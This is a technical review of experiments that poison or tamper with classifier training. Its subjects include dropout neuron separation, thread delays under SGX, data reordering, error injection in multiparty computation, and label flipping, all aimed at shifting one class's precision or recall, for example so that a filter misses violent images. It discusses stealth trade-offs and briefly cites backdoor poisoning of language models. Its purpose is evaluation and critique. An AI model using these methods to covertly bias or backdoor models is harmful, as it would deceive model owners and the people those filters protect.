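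The researchers first raised the probability of selecting a target example from 0.01% to 100%. Precision and accuracy both fell quickly, but precision began to fall first. The attack is useful in the range where precision has started to fall and accuracy has not. The researchers place this range below a probability of about 0.1%, or roughly 54 selections over the whole run on CIFAR-10. Above 10%, or about 5,400 selections, the attack ruins the entire model. At 100%, only the separated neurons learn from images of planes, and they learn from nothing else. The same effect took more selections on MNIST than on CIFAR-10.

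Yuan and colleagues then kept the probability at 0.01% and separated 1%, 3%, 5%, 10% or 20% of the neurons. The loss of precision became obvious at 10%. At 20%, accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped below 80%, nearly three points below the honest average. An owner who knows roughly what accuracy to expect might notice that, so they advise a stealthy attacker to separate less than 20%. On MNIST, the share of separated neurons made much less difference.

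These sweeps show that the attacker can trade stealth for strength. They lack a control run in which the separated neurons learn from no examples. Untrained neurons keep their random starting weights and add noise to every prediction when they join in after training. Some of the lost accuracy may come from this noise and have nothing to do with the target class. The noise is a less likely explanation for the bias, because random weights would not push predictions so reliably towards the class the attacker chose.

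### Ten planes in one epoch

To test whether a handful of images is enough for the attack, Yuan and colleagues chose ten correctly labelled images of planes, about 0.2% of the planes in the training set. They let the separated neurons learn from these images during only one of the 12 epochs, and repeated the experiment for different epochs, averaging five runs each time. When the attack took place before the sixth epoch, plane precision fell by about 20 points.

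Attacks in later epochs were weaker. Yuan and colleagues suggest that Adam's learning rate shrinks towards the end of training, so the last gradients have less effect. This is doubtful because Adam keeps the learning rate it is given unless the program adds a schedule, and the paper mentions none. The weights of the separated neurons also have almost no gradient history that could shrink their steps. Another possible explanation is that the earlier layers are less specialised at the start of training. Neurons that learn from planes then may later respond to many kinds of image, while neurons that learn from planes near the end may respond mostly to planes and cause fewer false positives. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

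### Lowering recall instead

The same method can make a model avoid a class. The attacker lets the separated neurons learn from a few examples of every class except the target, so they learn to push predictions away from it. The model then needs stronger evidence to predict the target class, which raises precision and lowers recall for that class. An attacker could use this version to make a filter miss violent images specifically.

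On CIFAR-10, Yuan and colleagues report that the recall attack can reduce a class's recall by 50% with a "small change" in accuracy. They do not make clear whether they mean 50 points or half of the original 84.5%. Either way, accuracy falls more than under the precision attack. A class with a 10% share that loses 42 to 50 points of recall takes 4.2 to 5 points off accuracy. The model also stops mistaking other images for planes, but the network trained without the attack made only about 154 such mistakes in 10,000 images, so correcting them all would restore at most 1.5 points. The net loss should therefore be between about 2.7 and 5 points, unless the attack improves other predictions. With 100 equally common classes, the same fall in recall would lower accuracy by less than half a point, but nobody has reported the recall attack on CIFAR-100.

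### Attacking without labels

The blind neuron separation attack tries to work without labels, which an attacker who has replaced only the dropout function usually can't access. At the last dropout layer, images of the same class tend to have similar activations. The attacker runs a clustering algorithm on each batch's activations, waits for a cluster of at least ten images, and lets the separated neurons learn from the first ten. The attack happens only once per training run because, without labels, the attacker can't find the same class again in the next batch.

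Yuan and colleagues made one run for each of the 12 epochs on CIFAR-10. The table shows six of them. Honest training reached an average accuracy of 82.8%.

| Epoch of attack | Selected images | Accuracy | Precision of main class | Recall of main class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 of 10 planes | 81.2% | 84.6% to 76.1% | 84.5% to 89.9% |
| 5 | 5 of 10 horses | 81.2% | 88.1% to 85.1% | 85.3% to 87.3% |
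| 8 | 8 of 10 frogs | 75.2% | 84.0% to 45.2% | 88.8% to 97.9% |
| 9 | Mostly deer, some horses | 78.6% | 68.5% to 70.9% | 68.1% to 54.7% |
| 10 | All trucks | 73.4% | 88.4% to 41.8% | 89.5% to 99.1% |
| 12 | All cars | 79.2% | 92.0% to 74.2% | 91.7% to 96.1% |

In 11 of the 12 runs the model moved towards the most common class in the cluster. The exception was the ninth epoch, when it moved towards horses although most of the selected images showed deer. This is good evidence that the selected images set the direction of the bias.

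Cluster purity seems to matter a great deal. Precision fell by only 3 to 5 points in the three runs where no more than five of the ten images shared a class, but by 18 to 47 points in the five runs where at least eight did. Yuan and colleagues conclude that clustering works well enough from the second epoch onwards, but the clusters in the third and fifth epochs were still half mixed. Several of the strongest results came from late epochs, when the clusters were purer, whereas late attacks were weaker in the ten-plane test, which used pure groups throughout. We can't tell from the blind runs which pattern is typical, because there was only one run per epoch and the target classes differed.

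Blind attacks also reduce accuracy more. The strongest lowered it by 9.4 points, which most owners would notice. The blind run from the fourth epoch lowered plane precision to 58.0% and accuracy to 78.7%, whereas the attack with labels lowered precision to 65.1% with accuracy at 81.3%. Part of this gap is due to selection, because only the result with labels is the best of five.

A more basic limitation is that the attacker cannot choose the target. A blind attack on Ana's filter might just as easily make it block harmless pictures. Yuan and colleagues suggest two remedies but tested neither. An attacker who knows the label of one training image could wait for the cluster that contains it. Alternatively, the attacker could use another model to guess what each cluster shows.

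The method also depends on having few classes. A batch of 128 images from CIFAR-10 contains about 13 of each class, so a cluster of ten is easy to find. A batch of the same size from CIFAR-100 contains one or two of each, so ten images of the same class would almost never appear together. A blind attacker would have to accept a mixture of similar classes unless the batches were much larger.

### Replication

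No independent replication appears to have been published by December 2026. This is probably due to lack of interest rather than expense, since Yuan and colleagues released their code with a script for reproducing the results, and the networks are small enough to train on a single graphics card.

In *One RNG to Rule Them All*, Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi (2026) survey how an attacker could exploit randomness in machine learning. They list the dropout attack as an example of tampering with a machine learning framework, which they consider more powerful but less covert than tampering with a random seed or a third-party library. For their own demonstration, they altered a network's starting weights rather than dropout.

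A useful replication would report the average and spread of the attacked runs on CIFAR-100, include a control in which the separated neurons learn from no examples, and try an optimiser other than Adam. It would also need a newer network, because Yuan and colleagues tested neuron separation only on networks with a dropout layer just before the output and a dropout rate of about one half. Many current models are built differently.

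### Where dropout is still in use

The dropout rate limits how many neurons the attacker can hide. If the attacker hides a share *s* of the neurons and the overall rate is *r*, the mask must drop the remaining neurons at a rate of (*r* − *s*)/(1 − *s*). With *r* at 50% and *s* at 10%, this gives the 44% described above. With *r* at 10% and *s* at 10%, the mask would never drop the remaining neurons. It would switch off the same neurons for almost every example, which anyone comparing two masks would notice. Yuan and colleagues did not test neuron separation at low rates.

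Language models now normally use low dropout rates, if they use dropout at all. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) traces the decline from 0.5 in the original work on dropout to 0.1 in models such as BERT and GPT-2. No dropout rate is reported for later open models such as LLaMA. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from a huge body of text, often passes through the data only once, which leaves little chance to overfit. Liu and colleagues trained models of up to 1.4 billion parameters with and without dropout, and those without it did better.

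Developers often reintroduce dropout when they adapt a pretrained model to a narrower task, because they go through a small dataset several times. Liu and colleagues used it at this stage even in models that had trained without it. They set the rate to 0.15 for one task that sorts pairs of sentences into three classes. At that rate, a class that makes up a third of the data would be too large for the sample dropping attack, but neuron separation with a small group would still be possible in principle.

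Another form of dropout, layer dropout, may be coming back. It saves computation by skipping whole layers of the network for randomly chosen examples. *Don't Drop Dropout* (Elhoushi, Pretko and colleagues, 2026) reports that layer dropout is standard in large vision models but has largely disappeared from language model pretraining. The paper's experiments suggest that it could cut training computation by up to 25% without making the model worse. An attacker who controlled which layers were skipped could decide which examples each layer learns from, but could not isolate a few neurons within a layer, so exploiting layer dropout would require redesigning the existing attack.

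Image classifiers are closer to the networks that Yuan and colleagues attacked. *Dropout Layer*, a documentation page from Ultralytics, which makes widely used vision software, notes that many convolutional networks reserve dropout for the final classifier. The company's YOLO26 classifiers have a single dropout layer where the attack requires it, between 1,280 features and the output. But its default rate is zero, so an attacker confined to that layer can do nothing unless the user turns dropout on.

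The old design seems to survive best in medical imaging. Laçi, Sevrani and Iqbal (2025), in *Deep learning approaches for classification tasks in medical X-ray, MRI, and ultrasound*, reviewed 80 studies from 2014 to 2024. Custom convolutional networks accounted for 36% of the studies and VGG-16 for another 7.5%. Half of the studies had between 1,000 and 10,000 images, few enough to make overfitting a real danger, and 46% used Adam. The review does not include a count of studies that used dropout.

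Some studies do tune the dropout rate. *Decision processes in 3D structural MRI schizophrenia classification evaluated with saliency maps* describes networks with dropout in the last fully connected layers, at a rate that the researchers raised until accuracy on validation images began to fall. *Alzheimer's disease detection from structural brain MRI using FFA U-Net segmentation* reports accuracies of 98.4%, 98.9% and 98.2% at rates of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, although its dropout is inside a module of the network and not just before the output. A developer worried about dropout attacks could have chosen 0.3 and lost half a percentage point of accuracy, but even that rate leaves ample room for an attacker to hide a tenth of the neurons.

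## Experiments that tamper with other steps of training

If dropout is switched off, an attacker cannot exploit it but may still control another part of training, such as the order of the images or the timing of the updates. Researchers have attacked several of these steps, but most measured only overall accuracy, so it is often unclear whether an attack affected one class or made the classifier worse on all of them.

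### Where chance enters a training run

Prabhu and colleagues list the random choices in machine learning and what an attacker could gain from each. The table shows the entries that concern ordinary training.

| Step | What chance decides | What an attacker could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the data | Which examples the model trains on | Missing or unbalanced classes, lower accuracy |
| Forming batches | Which examples appear together, and when | Lower accuracy, slower training, backdoors, unequal accuracy across groups |
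| Augmentation | How the program crops, flips or recolours each image | Backdoors that preserve accuracy |
| Starting weights | The network's initial values | Lower accuracy, longer training |
| Fractional max-pooling | Which regions of an image a layer summarises | Poor results on new images |
| Dropout | Which neurons are off | Exclusion of certain classes |

Much of the map describes possible attacks. Prabhu and colleagues know of no attack on pooling, for example. They write that tampered augmentation can lower accuracy for a class, but the attack they describe is a backdoor, and they give no per-class figures. The attacks on starting weights that they cite harm the whole model. Shuffling that no one has tampered with can also make accuracy unequal across groups.

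Anyone who knows the seed, the number from which a random number generator starts, can work out the starting weights, the batch order and the dropout masks in advance. Some seeds are easy to guess, since Keras, a popular interface for building networks, uses a fixed string by default. An attacker who knows the seed can predict which batches will contain unusually many images of one class. This knowledge does not let the attacker change anything by itself, but an attack on the timing of updates can use those batches.

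### Delaying a training thread

Asynchronous training runs several threads at once. Each thread takes its own batch, computes a gradient and updates the shared weights without waiting for the others. This saves time, and it normally works because the threads keep roughly the same pace. *Game of Threads* (Sanchez Vicarte, Schreiber and colleagues, 2020) showed how an attacker can bias a model by disrupting that pace.

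Their attacker controls the operating system of a cloud machine but cannot touch the data or the computation. The owner trains inside Intel SGX, which keeps a program's memory safe from the operating system. The operating system still decides when each thread runs, and the attack uses this power in four steps:

1. The attacker watches the batches that one thread draws. To count cats, for example, the operating system marks the memory pages that hold cat images as missing, so every attempt to read one triggers an interruption.
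2. When a batch contains far more cats than usual, the attacker pauses the thread before it computes the gradient.
3. The other threads finish training. On the way they reduce the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, from 0.1 to 0.001. The paused thread keeps the old rate.
4. The attacker wakes the thread, which uses a learning rate 100 times too high on a batch full of cats. The attacker then kills the thread and training ends.

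The extra cat images in the batch raise the "cat" logit. The attack has to come at the end of training, because the model would gradually recover if normal training continued. The attacker also needs to know which images are cats, which may be possible because the owner used a public dataset. An attacker who can tell the classes apart but not identify them can still bias the model towards one class, but won't know which.

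Skewed batches occur by chance. A batch of 64 images from CIFAR-10 contains about six cats on average. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues expect one or two batches over 200 epochs to be about 30% cats, and about six to be at least 28% cats.

They tested the attack on a ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network that was over 90% accurate on CIFAR-10. The table gives their averages over ten runs for the settings they consider practical. An untampered model assigns about 10% of test images to each class.

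| Batch size | Target class in batch | Delayed threads | Images labelled "car" / "cat" / "horse" when that class is the target | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 20% | 4 | 11.1% / 16.7% / 17.3% | 98.9% / 93.3% / 92.7% |
| 64 | 30% | 2 | 32.9% / 26.4% / 36.6% | 77.1% / 83.6% / 73.4% |
| 32 | 40% | 1 | 23.1% / 37.3% / 36.4% | 86.9% / 72.7% / 73.6% |

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues do not report accuracy, precision or recall for these settings, so the last column gives the limits implied by the prediction rates. Only 10% of the test images are cats, so a model that labels 37.3% of them "cat" must mislabel at least 27.3% of all test images. Its precision for cats is therefore at most 27% and its accuracy at most 72.7%, a loss that any owner who tests accuracy would notice.

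The attack could be stealthier with batches of 128. A model that labels 17.3% of images "horse" has a precision of at most 58% for horses, but its accuracy could in principle be close to normal. We can't tell whether it was without the accuracy figures. By comparison, the model in the neuron separation attack labelled about 14.6% of images "plane", judging by its precision and recall, and lost 1.5 points of accuracy.

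These figures come from a simulation that loaded a trained network and applied the harmful updates directly. A separate test on an SGX machine showed that an operating system can detect a skewed batch and delay the thread, but the test program only imitated the steps of training and did not compute gradients. The setting with two delayed threads may also be harder to arrange than the table suggests, because it needs two batches with 30% of the target class and a run may contain only one.

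The large learning rate is the easiest part of the attack to block, for example by making all threads wait for one another after each epoch. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues therefore devised a version that works with the small final rate. Many threads take skewed batches, compute their gradients from the same weights, and then apply them one after another. Because the batches are skewed, the gradients point in similar directions instead of largely cancelling out, as gradients from ordinary batches would. This version also shifted predictions towards the target class, although the tests used 20 to 1,000 attack threads. Accuracy started at 93% and fell as the number of threads grew.

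### Changing the order of the data

Reordering the data requires less access. An attacker who controls a disk, a file system or the code that loads images can do it without altering any images or labels.

The order of the batches matters because each step changes the weights at which the program computes the next gradient. Over one epoch, this adds a correction that depends on the order and is, to a first approximation, proportional to the square of the learning rate. The effect is large even in honest training. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) attributes 83–87% of the size of an epoch's total gradient to the order of the examples when that order is random. These contributions normally cancel out over many epochs, but an attacker can choose an order that prevents this.

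*Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that changes the order of the training data without access to the model. The attacker records the data during the first epoch and trains a small substitute network on the same batches. In later epochs, the attacker ranks the examples by the substitute's loss and supplies them in a harmful order, such as lowest loss first.

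With batches of 32, reordering whole batches lowered the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network from 90.5% to between 78% and 80%. Regrouping individual images into new batches lowered the best accuracy to between 26% and 31%, which the networks reached in the first epoch, before the attack began. On AG News, a collection of news texts, reordering whole batches changed accuracy by less than one percentage point at this batch size.

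The effect of reordering also depends on how the program prepares its batches. When it drew fresh batches and augmentations in every epoch, reordering whole batches lowered the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Run-to-run variation could hide a loss that small, but the loss is useful to the attacker only if some class's precision or recall also shifts. Shumailov and colleagues report overall accuracy and do not break it down by class.

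The closest these studies came to a per-class attack was a single epoch, the tenth, in which every batch contained images of only one class. It set training back for more than 90 epochs. This is weak evidence about bias towards a class, because normal training followed and would have corrected much of any such bias. A per-class attacker would more plausibly save batches rich in the target class for the end of the run, which none of these studies tried. Such an attack would probably make the network predict that class too often, as the discussion of prior shift in the theory section suggests.

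Another method from Shumailov and colleagues could in principle give an attacker finer control. The attacker computes the gradient that a batch of poisoned images would produce, then samples 300 batches of genuine images and feeds the network the one whose gradient is most similar. The researchers used this to plant backdoors. With batches of 32, full knowledge of the model and a trigger that covered the whole image, the network gave 91% of triggered images the attacker's chosen label. Accuracy on clean images was 78.5%, against 79.6% for training without the attack. An attacker might use the same method to imitate a batch of violent images labelled "benign", which would make it a per-class attack on Ana's filter. The backdoor results make this plausible, but ordinary violent images lack a conspicuous trigger, so their classification may be harder to shift.

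### Killing neurons with a few images

Many networks use rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which output zero whenever their input is negative. If a unit's input becomes negative for every training example, the unit always outputs zero, passes back no gradient and may never recover. In *Let the Neurons Die*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tried to cause this in a fully connected network trained on MNIST.

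Their first attack changes only the order of the data. The attacker knows the model and the training data, and builds a short sequence of images to put at the start of training. For each position in the sequence, the attacker tries every unused image from a pool of 5,000 and keeps the one that makes the sum of a chosen layer's weights lowest. A sequence of 100 images takes nearly half a million short trials. The table shows how much lower accuracy was than in training without the attack.

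| After epoch | 20 images (points) | 50 images (points) | 75 images (points) | 100 images (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.06 | 0.23 | 1.01 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 1.25 | 1.68 | 1.63 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.89 |

The gap was widest after the second epoch and then partly closed. Each column describes one run with one seed, so differences of half a point may be due to chance. The 50-image sequence even ended with a smaller deficit than the 20-image one. Li and colleagues do not report precision or recall, and the attack was not meant to favour any class.

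The second kind of attack by Li and colleagues adds 200 synthetic images, all labelled as the same digit, to the 60,000 genuine ones. To make these images, the attacker damages a separate copy of the network, either with the harmful sequence or by rearranging its weights, then designs images whose gradients match the updates the damaged copy would receive from that digit. The owner shuffles the enlarged dataset and trains a fresh network on it. Li and colleagues repeated this for each digit and both ways of damaging the copy.

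After five epochs, most of these networks were 86–88% accurate, compared with about 96% for honest training. Images labelled "nine", however, did no noticeable harm when the attacker used the harmful sequence. When the attacker rearranged the weights, the "nine" network recovered sharply by the end of the fourth epoch. The "six" network stayed at 86–87% until then and jumped to 94–95% in the fifth. A mixture of 2,000 synthetic images from all ten digits caused only temporary damage with either method.

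Li and colleagues treat this as general damage and measured only overall accuracy, but the networks may instead have never recognised one of the digits. That would lower accuracy by roughly 9 to 11 points, much as the sample dropping attack did with the digit zero. It would also explain why so many different networks settled at nearly the same accuracy, and why some recovered in a single jump. If so, these are per-class attacks on recall, although the affected digit need not be the one on the poisoned labels. A confusion matrix would show whether this happened, and the released code should make it easy to produce one.

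Silencing neurons for one class does not always produce a per-class attack. In *FooBaR*, Breier, Hou and colleagues (2021) used hardware faults to force some ReLUs to zero during training on images of a target class. This created a backdoor that responds to specially crafted inputs, while accuracy on ordinary images remained high.

### Adding errors to hidden multiplications

Organisations sometimes want to train a model on their combined data without showing that data to one another. Secure multiparty computation allows this by splitting every number into shares that reveal nothing individually. Several servers compute on the shares without seeing the data, the weights or the gradients. The more efficient protocols are only passively secure, meaning their guarantees hold only if every server follows the rules.

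*Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC* (Jagielski, Rachuri and colleagues, 2025) studies a server that breaks the protocol's rules. In nearly all passively secure protocols, such a server can add an error *ε* of its choice to the result of a multiplication, turning *x* × *y* into *x* × *y* + *ε*. It has to choose *ε* without knowing *x* or *y*.

This is enough to control much of the training. In logistic regression, a simple classifier with one layer of weights, the gradient for each weight is (*p* − *y*) × the matching input feature, where *p* is the predicted probability of class 1 and *y* is 1 for examples of that class and 0 for others. Adding an error to this product shifts the gradient by a fixed amount. Adding an error to *p*, which Jagielski and colleagues call gradient scaling, makes an example push the model strongly towards one class. In a neural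 network, the server can also force all the ReLUs to zero for an example, so that the example affects almost nothing except the last layer's biases, the constants added to its outputs.

One experiment measures harm to a group. Five simulated parties each contributed 1,000 census records from one US state, and the attacker tried to make the model perform worse for California. The attacker needed to know which records came from California. The figures are averages over ten trials.

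| Model and attack | California | Average of other states |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, scaling | 74.8% to 67.3% (−7.5 points) | 75.3% to 73.1% (−2.2 points) |
| Neural network, scaling | 72.4% to 65.2% (−7.2 points) | 73.7% to 71.0% (−2.7 points) |
| Neural network, zeroing | 75% to 71.4% (−3.6 points) | 76% to 73.1% (−2.9 points) |

Scaling lowered accuracy about three times as much for California as for the other states, while zeroing affected California about as much as the others. If the test set had equal numbers from each state, overall accuracy would fall by about 3 to 4 points in all three cases. Jagielski and colleagues say that an accuracy test could detect the fairness attack.

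The scaling attack pushed records from California, which is a subpopulation rather than a class, towards class 1. It very likely changed the precision and recall of class 1 too, but the paper reports neither. The other attacks on predictions were backdoors and attacks on five chosen examples. For logistic regression, they succeeded almost every time and lowered average accuracy by at most 2.3 points.

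The same power could produce a per-class attack that Jagielski and colleagues did not test. Suppose that a two-class model computes *p* with the usual sigmoid formula and has a bias in its last layer. Training adjusts that bias until the average of *p* − *y* over the training examples is close to zero, which makes the average predicted probability equal to the class share. A server that adds a constant *δ* to *p* in every training step changes this balance:

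average predicted probability = class share − *δ*

With *δ* = −0.05, the finished model's average probability for class 1 would be about 5 percentage points too high. This would resemble the constant push in the theory section, where a small shift barely lowers accuracy. The server would not need to know the labels, the weights or the order of the data, because *δ* never changes. These predictions follow from the way the model trains, but an experiment would be needed to measure the effect on precision, recall and accuracy in a real network.

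Jagielski and colleagues simulated the protocol in floating-point arithmetic, whereas real protocols usually use fixed-point numbers. They also tested only small models, which are typical of this field because the protocols are slow.

### Comparing the routes

| Route | Access needed | Control over one class | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed threads | Operating system, asynchronous training, a way to identify the class | Attacker picks the class, but the size of the shift varies widely | More than 3 to more than 17 points with batches of 32 or 64, unknown with batches of 128 |
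| Reordered data | Storage or data loading | Not measured | From almost none to near-total failure |
| Harmful first images | Full knowledge of model and data, control of order | Not measured | 0.3 to 0.9 points after five epochs |
| Synthetic images | Full knowledge of model and data, ability to add images | Not measured, but losses fit the disappearance of one digit | Usually 8 to 10 points |
| Errors in multiparty training | One server in a passively secure protocol | Shown for one state's records, not for a class | About 3 to 4 points |

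Only the thread attack has been shown to change a chosen class's results on ordinary inputs, and in six of its nine practical settings the owner would probably notice the loss of accuracy. On the published results, neuron separation offers an attacker a better trade-off, but it requires control of the dropout masks. The multiparty attack might do even better, because the attacker can make a constant error as small as they like, but it has the fewest potential victims because few owners train this way. Reordering has many possible points of entry, but there is no evidence that it can target a chosen class.

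These attacks also differ in when they can succeed during training. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) tested backdoors in a language model during fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a task. Poisoned examples at the start were mostly ineffective because later clean training erased the backdoor, but 100 or more at the end were enough for a very effective attack. Later clean training can also undo the thread attack, so its attacker must be able to act at the very end of a run. Neuron separation can succeed early in a run because its mask keeps later examples from undoing the bias. An attacker with only brief access at the start of a run would find it hard to shift a class through data order alone.

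## Experiments that change labels or training data

An attacker who supplies labels or examples doesn't need access to the training machines. For example, Ana's label vendor could mark some violent images as "benign" and change nothing else in the training run.

### What relabelling does to two classes

A network trained on those labels classifies some new violent images as benign. Each of these errors moves an image from the diagonal of the confusion matrix to the "benign" column, which lowers recall for "violent" and precision for "benign". Recall for "benign" and precision for "violent" tend to rise slightly, because the model requires stronger evidence to classify an image as violent.

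A simple calculation gives a rough idea of how many labels the vendor has to change. Suppose "violent" and "benign" are the only likely classes for an image, and its true probability of being violent is *p*. If the vendor relabels a random share *f* of all violent images, similar images carry the label "violent" with a probability of only *p* × (1 − *f*). A network that learns these frequencies predicts "violent" only if the product is above one half, which means:

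*p* > 1 / (2 × (1 − *f*))

Without relabelling, the threshold is 50%. It rises to 56% if the vendor flips 10% of the violent labels, 67% at 25%, 83% at 40% and 100% at 50%. If the vendor flips fewer than half, the network should still recognise unmistakably violent images. Flipping 10% moves the boundary by only about 0.22 in log-odds. In the theory section's hypothetical case, a shift of that size would change about 0.7% of predictions and reduce accuracy by less than 0.1 points.

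The calculation assumes the vendor picks images at random. Flipping the labels of images that resemble one another should be more effective, because *f* is then much higher among those images than in the class as a whole.

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) found in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* that attacks relying only on knowledge of the training data, including label flipping, are weak at lowering overall accuracy and often fail against deep networks. This does not rule out label flipping as a per-class attack, which is meant to leave overall accuracy nearly unchanged. The paper's list of attackers' aims covers single examples, triggers and overall accuracy, but not individual classes. A later survey, *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), includes "single-class attacks", which disrupt all examples of one class and preserve performance on the others.

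Overall scores can't show whether an attack damaged many classes or only a few, but per-class figures can. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports that untargeted label flipping at a 10% rate lowered one linear model's accuracy by 6.6 points and its macro-averaged F1 by 0.068. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, lost at most 0.75 points of accuracy. The paper concludes from the similar falls in accuracy and F1 that the damage was broad, but damage confined to two classes can produce similar falls. If a perfect model with ten equal classes began to assign two-thirds of one class to another, it would lose about 6.7 points of accuracy and about 0.075 of macro-averaged F1.

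*FGSM Attack Transferability from Simulation to Quantum Hardware in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) measured how many attacks a small two-class quantum classifier caught after some of its training labels were changed. The training pool contained 1,134 examples of attacks. Relabelling 5% or 10% of them as benign had no effect, and the model still caught every attack in the test set. At 15%, it missed 38.7% of attacks. Converting scores to labels with a threshold could produce such a jump if many attacks had similar scores, but chance may also have contributed, since accuracy had a standard deviation of 8 points across untampered versions of the model. The relabelling probably also lowered overall accuracy noticeably. If attacks made up about 71% of the test set, as they did in training, missing that many would lower accuracy by 27 points, and fewer false alarms could offset only about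 half of that.

### Supplanters and victims

Zhao and Lao tried to improve on plain label flipping by altering the images as well. In their setting, an owner continues training an already trained network on new images, some of which come from the attacker. The attacker needs to know at least the network's design and its weights before the retraining.

They define two goals for an attacker. One is to make the model put as many images as possible into a chosen "supplanter" class. The other is to make the model stop recognising a chosen "victim" class but work normally on all the others, which is an attack on that class's recall.

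To make "airplane" the supplanter, the attacker could start with a photograph of a frog, calculate how each pixel affects the logits, and change the pixels to raise the "frog" logit and lower the "airplane" logit. The attacker then labels the result "airplane". Zhao and Lao reason that an image with almost no airplane features forces the network to expand the region it treats as "airplane" as far as possible.

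The victim attack uses equal numbers of altered images from every class. In the main experiment, the victim was "truck". The attacker alters the truck images as before, so that the network scores them higher as trucks and lower as airplanes, and labels them "airplane". Images from the other nine classes keep their true labels, and the attacker alters them to raise the logit of the true class. This is meant to keep the network's performance on those classes steady.

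Zhao and Lao measure the two attacks with two rates:

- The change-to-target rate is the share of images from other classes that the model newly assigns to the supplanter.
- The change-from-target rate is the share of a class's images that the model used to recognise and no longer does, minus any that it has newly learned to recognise. In other words, it is the recall that the class has lost, in percentage points.

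The printed formula for the second rate has the wrong sign. It subtracts the old recall from the new one, so a successful attack would score below zero, but the tables show losses as positive numbers. The figures for the first rate don't match its definition either. Zhao and Lao describe a rise "from 10% to ∼60%", but the rate for an unattacked model should be zero. An ordinary model assigns 10% of CIFAR-10 images to each class, so the figures probably give the share of all test images that the model assigns to the supplanter class.

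The supplanter attack is not designed to preserve accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network was 81% accurate before it was retrained on 1,000 images. When half of those images were poisoned, the rate for "airplane" reached 57.1% and accuracy fell to 44.6%. If 57.1% is the share of all images that the network labelled "airplane", its precision for that class was at most about 18%. Poisoning 10% of the retraining images cut accuracy to 63.6%.

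The victim attack is more selective. The table compares its results on the same network with the effect of flipping the truck labels without altering any images. The last column averages the recall losses over all ten classes, which gives the loss of accuracy because the classes are about equally common.

| Poisoned share of images | Truck recall lost by plain flipping (points) | Truck recall lost with altered images (points) | Largest loss in another class with altered images (points) | Implied accuracy loss with altered images (points) |
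|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 | 7.9 | 3.5 | 0.2 |
| 20% | 3.2 | 15.8 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| 30% | 5.0 | 28.6 | 5.9 | 2.8 |
| 40% | 5.8 | 38.1 | 6.4 | 4.1 |
| 50% | 8.0 | 51.1 | 5.3 | 5.5 |

Zhao and Lao emphasise the last row, where the model lost 51.14 points of truck recall and no other class lost more than 5.27. But overall accuracy also fell by 5.5 points, which an owner who knows that the network used to be 81% accurate would notice. The second row suits a stealthy attacker better, since an accuracy loss of 1.2 points could pass for run-to-run variation.

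The retraining itself probably accounts for some of the smaller changes. Recall for deer fell and recall for airplanes rose under every method, even plain flipping, which hardly affected trucks. The rates compare each attacked model with the network before retraining, but a network retrained on clean images would be a better baseline.

Plain flipping did badly here partly because Zhao and Lao used a very low learning rate, 0.00001, so the network kept most of what it had already learned about trucks. At ten times that rate, flipping alone lowered truck recall by 41.3 points and no other class's recall by more than 3.2, for an implied accuracy loss of 3.0 points. Altering images at the same higher rate lowered truck recall by 65.9 points and accuracy by about 6.0. The advantage of altering images over plain flipping is therefore largest when the owner retrains at a low learning rate. Altering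 images also helps the attacker less on small datasets. With 100 retraining images, half of them poisoned, truck recall fell by only 4.9 points.

On ImageNet, Zhao and Lao added 100 poisoned images to 1,000 clean ones and lowered the victim class's recall by 62 points. Because ImageNet has 1,000 classes, that loss lowers overall accuracy by only about 0.06 points. Losses in the other 999 classes matter much more, since an average loss of one point in each would lower accuracy by about one point. Zhao and Lao say these classes were harder to control on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. They show the spread of the losses but don't give the change in overall accuracy, so the experiment shows that an attacker can damage one class among a thousand, but not that overall accuracy barely changes.

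### Flipped labels in federated learning

In federated learning, participants train copies of a shared model on their own data and send the updated weights to a server, which averages them. The server never sees the data, so a participant can change labels without anyone checking them.

In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020), Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues divided the CIFAR-10 training images evenly among 50 participants. In each of 200 rounds, the server picked five participants and averaged their models. Malicious participants relabelled all their images of one class as another and otherwise trained normally. The attack doesn't require knowledge of the model or changes to the training software. The results are averages over ten runs.

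When five malicious participants relabelled examples of one class as another, recall for the original class fell by 6.1 to 6.3 points across three class pairs. Recall for the substituted class rose by 1.6 to 3.0 points, and the combined change in the other eight classes was at most 0.34 points. These changes imply an accuracy loss of only 0.3 to 0.5 points. Similar attacks on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, lowered recall by 2.2 to 10.0 points.

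Larger groups of attackers did far more damage. The next table shows what happened when they relabelled dogs as cats.

| Malicious participants | Dog recall lost (points) |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0 |
| 4% | 3.2 |
| 10% | 7.9 |
| 20% | 25.4 |
| 30% | 49.5 |
| 40% | 69.2 |

(The loss at 10% is higher here than in the three-way comparison, perhaps because Tolpegin and colleagues ran the two experiments separately.)

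At 40%, the model no longer recognised any dogs, and accuracy had fallen from 78.3% to 74.4%. Dogs are 10% of the examples, so losing 69.2 points of dog recall would by itself lower accuracy by 6.9 points. Gains in the other classes must have offset about 3 of those points. Most of that gain probably came from cats that the model used to mistake for dogs. Accuracy falls less when the attacker merges two classes that the model already confuses.

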